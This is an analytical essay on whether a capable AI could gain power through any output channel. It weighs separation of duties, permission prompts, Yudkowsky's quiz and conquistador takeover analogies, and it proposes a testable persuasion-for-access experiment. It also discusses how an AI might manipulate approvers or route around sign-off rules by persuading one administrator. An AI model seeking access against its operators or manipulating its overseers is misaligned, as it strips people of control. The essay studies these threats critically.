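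People can also make many important decisions without anyone's approval, such as spending their savings, publishing an article, voting or leaving a job. A scientist can usually choose which idea to work on next. Blake Lemoine did not need permission to introduce LaMDA to a lawyer. A firm with three employees cannot assign four duties to four different people, and the founder of a larger firm may be able to overrule everyone else.

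The same is true even of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two-person rule governs the officers who handle and launch American nuclear weapons, but the president alone has the authority to order their use. The people who would carry out the order could refuse it if they believed it was illegal, but the rules do not require a second person to agree that it is wise.

Separation of duties therefore protects concentrated resources, such as a company's bank account, much better than it protects against influence spread over many people. It weakens the resources premise of the any-channel argument inside well-run institutions, but hardly affects the influence premise. A system that persuaded a million people to give 20 dollars each to a cause would have moved 20 million dollars without needing a second person to approve the total. But it would still have to get control of the money, and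 the organisation receiving it would probably have a treasurer, a bank and an auditor.

### The cost of checking

Suppose a company makes 200 payments a week and three people spend three minutes each checking every payment. That takes 30 hours a week, which at 50 dollars an hour costs about 78,000 dollars a year, or 780,000 over ten years. Suppose the checks prevent one fraud in that time. If the fraud would have cost 104,000 dollars, the median loss across all of ACFE's cases, the checks cost more than seven times what they save. If it would have cost the mean, about 1.46 million, they save nearly twice what they cost. The mean is the right figure for a long-run budget, but most managers will have seen a typical fraud rather than a ruinous one, so they are likely to think the checks wasteful.

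The pressure is much stronger when an AI agent asks for permission every minute or two. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Weak review by users played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In an overlapping group of 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. A quarter of interactive sessions with Anthropic's agent start with permission prompts switched off.

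People who switch off approval prompts may still supervise their agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. They may be saving their attention for the moments that need it. Organisations can support this by changing the approver's job as well as the software. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes moving people between tasks, having them regularly work without AI to keep their skills, and removing incentives to approve by default. A bonus based on the number of requests cleared would be one such incentive.

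Requiring several signatures also takes less time for rare decisions than for common ones. A company may make 10,000 payments a year but connect its AI to a new database only five times. If three people spend two hours each on every new connection, that takes 30 hours a year, as much time as the company in the earlier example spends on payments in a week. These decisions also matter most to the any-channel argument, because each one widens the AI's channel.

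A rule about new connections is only as strong as the rule about who may change it. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder noted that whether someone could ever read a file depends not only on the list of people who may read it, but also on who can alter the list, who can alter the rules for altering it, and so on. If three people must approve every new connection but one administrator can change that requirement alone, an adviser needs to persuade only the administrator.

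## Whether the argument assumes a near-omnipotent mind

Most versions of the any-channel argument never say how capable a "sufficiently capable" AI is. If a requirement for three signatures stops one AI, a defender of the argument can imagine a cleverer one that obtains all three, and if a bank's identity check stops that one, the defender can imagine one cleverer still. Because this can go on indefinitely, "sufficiently capable" ends up meaning "capable enough to gain power through this channel", which makes the claim true by definition of every channel, however limited.

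Some critics think the argument depends on picturing a mind that can do anything. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, objects to treating intelligence as a "boundless continuum of potency". He describes it as a set of separate devices, each with knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in a certain domain. In his view, people who fear AI have confused it with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and momentum of every particle and can calculate the whole future. A real system has to learn about objects and people one domain at a time, no faster than events happen. Without human cooperation, it would be an "impotent brain in a vat". (Pinker also pointed to how narrow the AI systems of the time were, but later systems have overtaken that argument.)

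*Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, compares belief in superintelligent AI to a religion because the imagined AI is omnipotent and omniscient. The comparison is a reason to be wary of believers, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. His more serious objection is that nobody can define intelligence except by pointing to people, so nobody knows whether it is a quantity that can keep increasing.

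In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar charge against Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calling its case "fundamentally untestable". They argue that no evidence available now can count against a theory that predicts only what future superintelligent systems will do. They run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, so they have an interest in the answer.

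The critics mainly target the book's claims about AI motives, but their charge also applies to the argument about output channels. When AI-run shops lost money in 2026, a defender of the argument could say the agents were not yet capable enough, and could say the same after every later failure.

### A ceiling for every channel

Capability is only skill at choosing outputs, so it helps only when some available output would work. The circular version of the argument wrongly assumes that capability can overcome any obstacle. For any channel and any particular set of people and checks, even the best possible use of the channel has only some chance of success. That chance is the channel's ceiling. More capability moves a system closer to the ceiling, but never above it.

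The ceiling on an AI's chance of success can be very low. It was about 1.1% for the perfectly rational clerk who doubted a request to connect the payment system. If an AI only tells mathematicians whether their proofs are valid, the ceiling on its chance of gaining a bank account must be close to zero.

The any-channel argument makes a substantive claim that may be false. Its defenders have to show that the limit on how much power any AI could gain is high for the channels people care about, and that systems people can build would get near that limit. They can address only the second point by supposing a smarter AI, because the limit applies however smart the AI is.

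A claim can also be hard to test and still be true. The prediction that well-run audits would hold against any AI, however capable, is just as hard to test. Both sides expected weak agents to run shops badly, so the losses are little evidence for either side. Great confidence in either claim should arouse suspicion.

Barnett and colleagues point out that power comes in degrees. Their example is Microsoft, which would be hard to switch off but could not easily take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through the same middle range of power, where people can observe problems and correct them. If so, systems that can gain a little access through narrow channels should appear well before any that can gain a great deal.

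Yudkowsky and Soares reply that methods which work on weak systems must also work, on the first try, on a system strong enough to win against humanity. They compare such systems to captive dragons that behave well until they are fully grown. This possibility is a good reason not to infer good intentions from good behaviour. It is a weaker objection to measuring ability, because testers can tell a system to pursue access instead of waiting to see whether it does so unprompted, though the system might still hide what it can do.

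### Feats that looked impossible

In 2026 Yudkowsky answered the charge of assuming omnipotence with an imaginary quiz show. A sceptic and a more experienced contestant guess whether a superintelligence could do various things, and the experienced one sometimes says no. For example, the experienced contestant says that no intelligence could cross space much faster than light, because it seems physically impossible and because other civilisations should have reached us by now if it were possible. The second reason is doubtful, since life may be very rare, but the answer shows that Yudkowsky accepts some limits on any mind.

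Most of the other questions are trick questions. The host asks how small a solar-powered factory could be if it had to build a complete copy of itself from raw materials. The sceptic guesses about ten metres across, with a week or so per copy, and doubts that anyone could build it. But some algae are already such factories. They are little more than a thousandth of a millimetre across and can copy themselves in about six hours. Several questions come from computer security, where researchers had already done things that sounded absurd, usually by exploiting a physical side effect that the designers had ignored.

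Yudkowsky argues that people too readily conclude that something is impossible because they can't see how to do it. His examples support that, but they don't show that most things which look impossible can be done, because he chose them knowing the answers. Suppose experts had called 1,000 feats impossible and people later achieved 30 of them. A quiz drawn only from those 30 would leave the audience thinking that experts are always wrong, when they had been right 97% of the time.

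Failures are much less memorable than successes, and researchers rarely write papers about attacks that didn't work. Inventors tried for centuries to build a perpetual motion machine, and none succeeded. Some security measures also hold however clever the attacker is. In the 1940s the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that no eavesdropper can read an encrypted message if its secret key is random, as long as the message and never reused. And some of the demonstrations in the quiz needed favourable conditions, such as a nearby device that the attacker already controlled.

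Yet even a 3% rate of surprises would matter to someone who has to guard many routes. If an AI had 50 routes to wider access, and each had an independent 3% chance of working despite looking impossible, the chance that at least one worked would be about 78%. With five routes, it would be about 14%. The quiz is therefore a better argument against connecting a system to many complicated machines than against letting it answer questions in a plain text window.

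The last question is what a superintelligence could do to a person by talking. Yudkowsky treats the brain as a badly secured computer, and his only experimental evidence is the AI-box role-plays. Sceptics say they could always refuse. Yudkowsky replies that a clever enough speaker might want them to believe that, since people who feel immune will go on talking. This is a good point about overconfidence, but it leaves open how much a superintelligence could influence a listener who takes the point seriously and ends the conversation.

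### An advantage over particular people

To get more access, an AI behind the purchasing clerk's terminal would need to be better than the clerk, her manager and the company's checks at whatever determines whether they grant it. This advantage is relative, and it can be far short of omnipotence.

Chess ratings illustrate how such advantages add up. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%. An AI with a 76% chance of winning each contest would win five in a row about 25% of the time. To succeed 90% of the time, it would need a lead of about 670 points, roughly the gap between a world champion and a strong club player. For ten contests, it would need about 790 points. Doubling the number of people the AI must outwit therefore raises the lead it needs by less than a fifth.

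This applies only to checks that are contests of skill. The warehouse worker who counts shelves is not trying to outthink anyone, and a lead of 2,000 points would not put shelves on the lorry. A relative advantage also shrinks if the people on the other side get help from an AI they have good reason to trust.

Cegłowski gives comic examples of superior minds that fail. Stephen Hawking could not have persuaded his cat to get into a carrier, and in the 1930s Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to cull the country's emus. But people get cats into carriers every day, using food or a closed door, and they decide where most pet cats live and whether they breed. Under a later bounty scheme, hunters claimed payment for about 57,000 emus in six months of 1934.

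Both examples still support part of Cegłowski's case, because the people won with hands, guns and money rather than words. He says an AI on a server would at first have to talk people into giving it such means. However, the AI would share a language with those people, whereas Hawking shared none with his cat.

### What the conquistadors had

The best-known historical case for relative advantage is the Spanish conquest of the Americas. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) argues that small groups with modest advantages in technology and experience have defeated far larger societies. Kokotajlo says he is not a historian and had not studied the cases in detail. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion.

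Hernán Cortés attacked the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons and 13 boats, by Kokotajlo's figures. But he had between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, so Spaniards made up only about 1% of the attacking force. The Aztecs had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors. Many of the allies came from Tlaxcala, where people had been thinking of rebelling before they joined him. He could negotiate with them because he had an interpreter, Malintzin. After the victory, the Spanish broke their treaties with the allies and ruled them too.

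Smallpox, which arrived with the Europeans, had killed an Aztec emperor the year before the siege. In Peru, it had probably killed the Inca emperor and his heir, and a civil war between two of the emperor's other sons followed. Francisco Pizarro reached this divided empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers.

Critics of the analogy think disease explains most of the result, since 90% or more of the native population eventually died. Kokotajlo answers that even a tenfold reduction would have left the Spanish hopelessly outnumbered. The critics reply that a society which loses most of its people also loses its chain of command, which weakens it much more than the deaths alone would. Both sides use too high a figure for 1521. The 90% figure covers roughly the following century, and the first epidemic in central Mexico killed perhaps a quarter to a half of the population. The lower death toll helps Kokotajlo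 a little, but it also makes the Spaniards' allies a more important part of the explanation.

Disease did not help Kokotajlo's third case, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque. He captured ports around the Indian Ocean, including Malacca, a city-state with a much larger population and army than his own, but he did not conquer the countries behind them. In Africa, Europeans held trading posts on the coast for about 400 years before they conquered most of the interior. Malaria was a major reason, and their guns did not help against it. A side with an advantage can be held back for a very long time by one obstacle that the advantage doesn't affect.

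People also remember successful conquests better than failed ones. Few remember Pánfilo de Narváez, who landed in Florida in 1528 with the same kinds of weapon as Cortés and led about 300 men inland. Four survivors of the expedition reached Mexico City eight years later.

The cases are good evidence that an outsider can win without being stronger than everyone else combined, especially against a divided opponent. They support the conversion premise, because Cortés used other people's grievances to turn a small force into an army. They are much weaker evidence about narrow channels. The Tlaxcalans had fought the Spanish before joining them and knew what Spanish weapons could do. An AI with only text would have to offer its allies something else, such as useful knowledge.

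### Clever people and powerful people

The cleverest people mostly don't run the world, though we might expect them to if intelligence led easily to power. Cegłowski describes his roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who spent his time smoking cannabis and playing a computer game. Barak and Edelman cite Swedish army tests on which company heads and mayors scored below doctors.

The best reply is that human beings are all very similar in intelligence, so comparing them with each other doesn't show how much intelligence matters. Height is a poor guide to who is best among professional basketball players because nearly all of them are tall, but it still matters in basketball. Kaj Sotala notes in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yet people decide whether chimpanzees keep their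 forests.

Even within the narrow human range, differences in ability at the very top seem to matter for some kinds of success. Sotala cites a long-running American study of more than 5,000 exceptionally talented young people. Within the top 1% of ability, 3.8% of the lowest quarter later earned a patent, compared with 7.5% of the highest quarter. In a group selected at 1 in 10,000, the figure was 19%, compared with about 1% of the general population. Of the highest quarter of the top 1%, 3% got tenure at a leading American university, compared with 0.4% of the lowest quarter.

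Patents and professorships are achievements, but they give their holders little power over other people. These figures are consistent with talent leading to discoveries while power depends more on ambition, charm, family and luck. Many clever people also prefer mathematics to politics, so their absence from high office is better evidence of what they wanted than of what they could have done.

An AI system that runs as millions of copies might be more like a company than a person. Microsoft has more than 200,000 employees, and although most of them aren't geniuses, together they can do things that no genius could do alone. But Microsoft's power also depends on contracts, bank accounts, buildings and courts that enforce its rights.

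The comparison between people and chimpanzees has a similar gap, because humans took thousands of generations to build up their power, using hands, language and accumulated tools. Cegłowski argues that intelligence is spread across a whole civilisation, and that Intel's best designers would need centuries to make a microchip if they were stranded on an island. An AI trained on human writing starts with much of that civilisation's knowledge, but without its factories.

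So the reply is a strong argument against the idea that great intelligence is of little use, but a much weaker argument that great intelligence is enough by itself when an AI can only send text to a clerk.

### How much more intelligence would help

Cegłowski himself accepts that there is no reason to think people are anywhere near the natural limit of intelligence. Sotala suggests they are not, because the biological constraints on human intelligence have nothing to do with how useful more of it would be. The width of the birth canal limits the size of a baby's head, and brains use a great deal of energy. It would be a coincidence if the benefits of more intelligence ran out at just the level where these constraints stopped it from increasing.

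His evidence from forecasting is that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead better than other forecasters in the same tournament predicted events 100 days ahead. They probably didn't consider vastly more factors than the others did. When people imagine how a situation will develop, they can usually keep track of about three causes at once, and a machine could keep track of many more.

Sotala also answers Pinker's claim that knowledge comes only at the pace of events. Chess players improve more by studying published games than by playing new ones, and the internet holds an enormous record of people talking, arguing and changing their minds. An AI could test its predictions against that record without waiting for anyone. The argument is persuasive about predicting people in general, but less so about predicting one clerk, or how managers will respond to a kind of request that no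 AI has made before.

Sotala concludes that no AI could make a single plan for world conquest that covers every possibility, because prediction has limits. An AI might, however, adapt to events faster than its opponents. That ability is much more modest than omniscience, but it would be enough to steer events by correction, which is still possible in a chaotic system.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a different middle position in a 2024 essay about the benefits of AI. He asked how much extra intelligence adds when other things are scarce. An air force needs both pilots and planes, and more pilots are no help once it has run out of planes. He listed five things that can be scarce or fixed in the same way:

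| Limiting factor | What it could mean for the clerk's AI |
|---|---|
| The speed of the outside world | The clerk reads at her usual pace, and the database team meets once a month |
| Missing data | Nobody has told the AI who can approve a connection |
| Intrinsic complexity | It cannot foresee a merger that will replace her manager |
| Constraints from people | Company rules require two signatures, and some managers dislike AI |
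| Physical laws | A text channel cannot move a shelf |

Amodei thinks intelligent systems gradually find ways around many of these limits, for example by designing better experiments, but never remove them completely. He estimates that in biology, millions of AI copies, each cleverer than a Nobel prizewinner and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, might achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Progress would be about ten times as fast, although the amount of thinking would have increased by far more.

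Amodei was describing an AI that has laboratories, money, cooperative regulators and people who want to help it. A system trying to gain access against its operators' wishes would have less help, so most of the five limits would be tighter. The exception is the limit that people impose, because Amodei assumes that a well-behaved AI would not want to break laws or harm anyone, whereas only enforced rules would hold back a hostile one.

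### A form that a test could refute

The claim stops being circular once its supporters specify a channel, a level of capability, a time limit and a set of checks. They also have to say what counts as success and how often they expect it. For instance:

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Channel | Text chat with one purchasing clerk in a mock company, who reports results back |
| Capability | A named model, with scores from separate tests of persuasion and forecasting |
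| Time limit | 30 working days |
| Checks | Two managers must approve any new connection, and one must first ask a colleague who does not use the AI |
| Success | The AI can read a mock supplier database that was closed to it at the start |
| Expected rate | At least 20% of runs |

The capability score has to come from other tests, because inferring it from how much access the system won would make the argument circular again. Researchers would also need comparison runs in which the same model only does the purchasing work, because managers may connect a useful system to the database even if it doesn't try to gain access. Only the difference between the two sets of runs in how often the model gained access would be evidence that choosing outputs to gain access had worked.

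If the true rate were 20%, a set of 30 runs would produce no successes only about once in 800 experiments, so that result would be strong evidence against the claim. It would not show that the channel was safe, because a rate of 5% would produce no successes in 30 runs about a fifth of the time, and even 5% would matter to a company with a thousand such clerks.

Researchers could then repeat the test with stronger models, keeping the channel and checks the same. If the success rate rises and then levels off at a low rate while the models keep improving at other tasks, the channel probably limits even stronger models to a low success rate. If the rate is still rising with the strongest model available, nobody yet knows how high it could go. Repeating the series with only yes/no answers would show how much a narrower channel reduces success.

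No such test can refute a claim about a system that nobody can build yet. But if a defender says a stronger model would have succeeded, critics can ask how much stronger it would need to be, and on which scores. The answer is a prediction that can be tested when such a model appears. A sceptic who trusts the two managers should say before the first run what success rate would change his mind.
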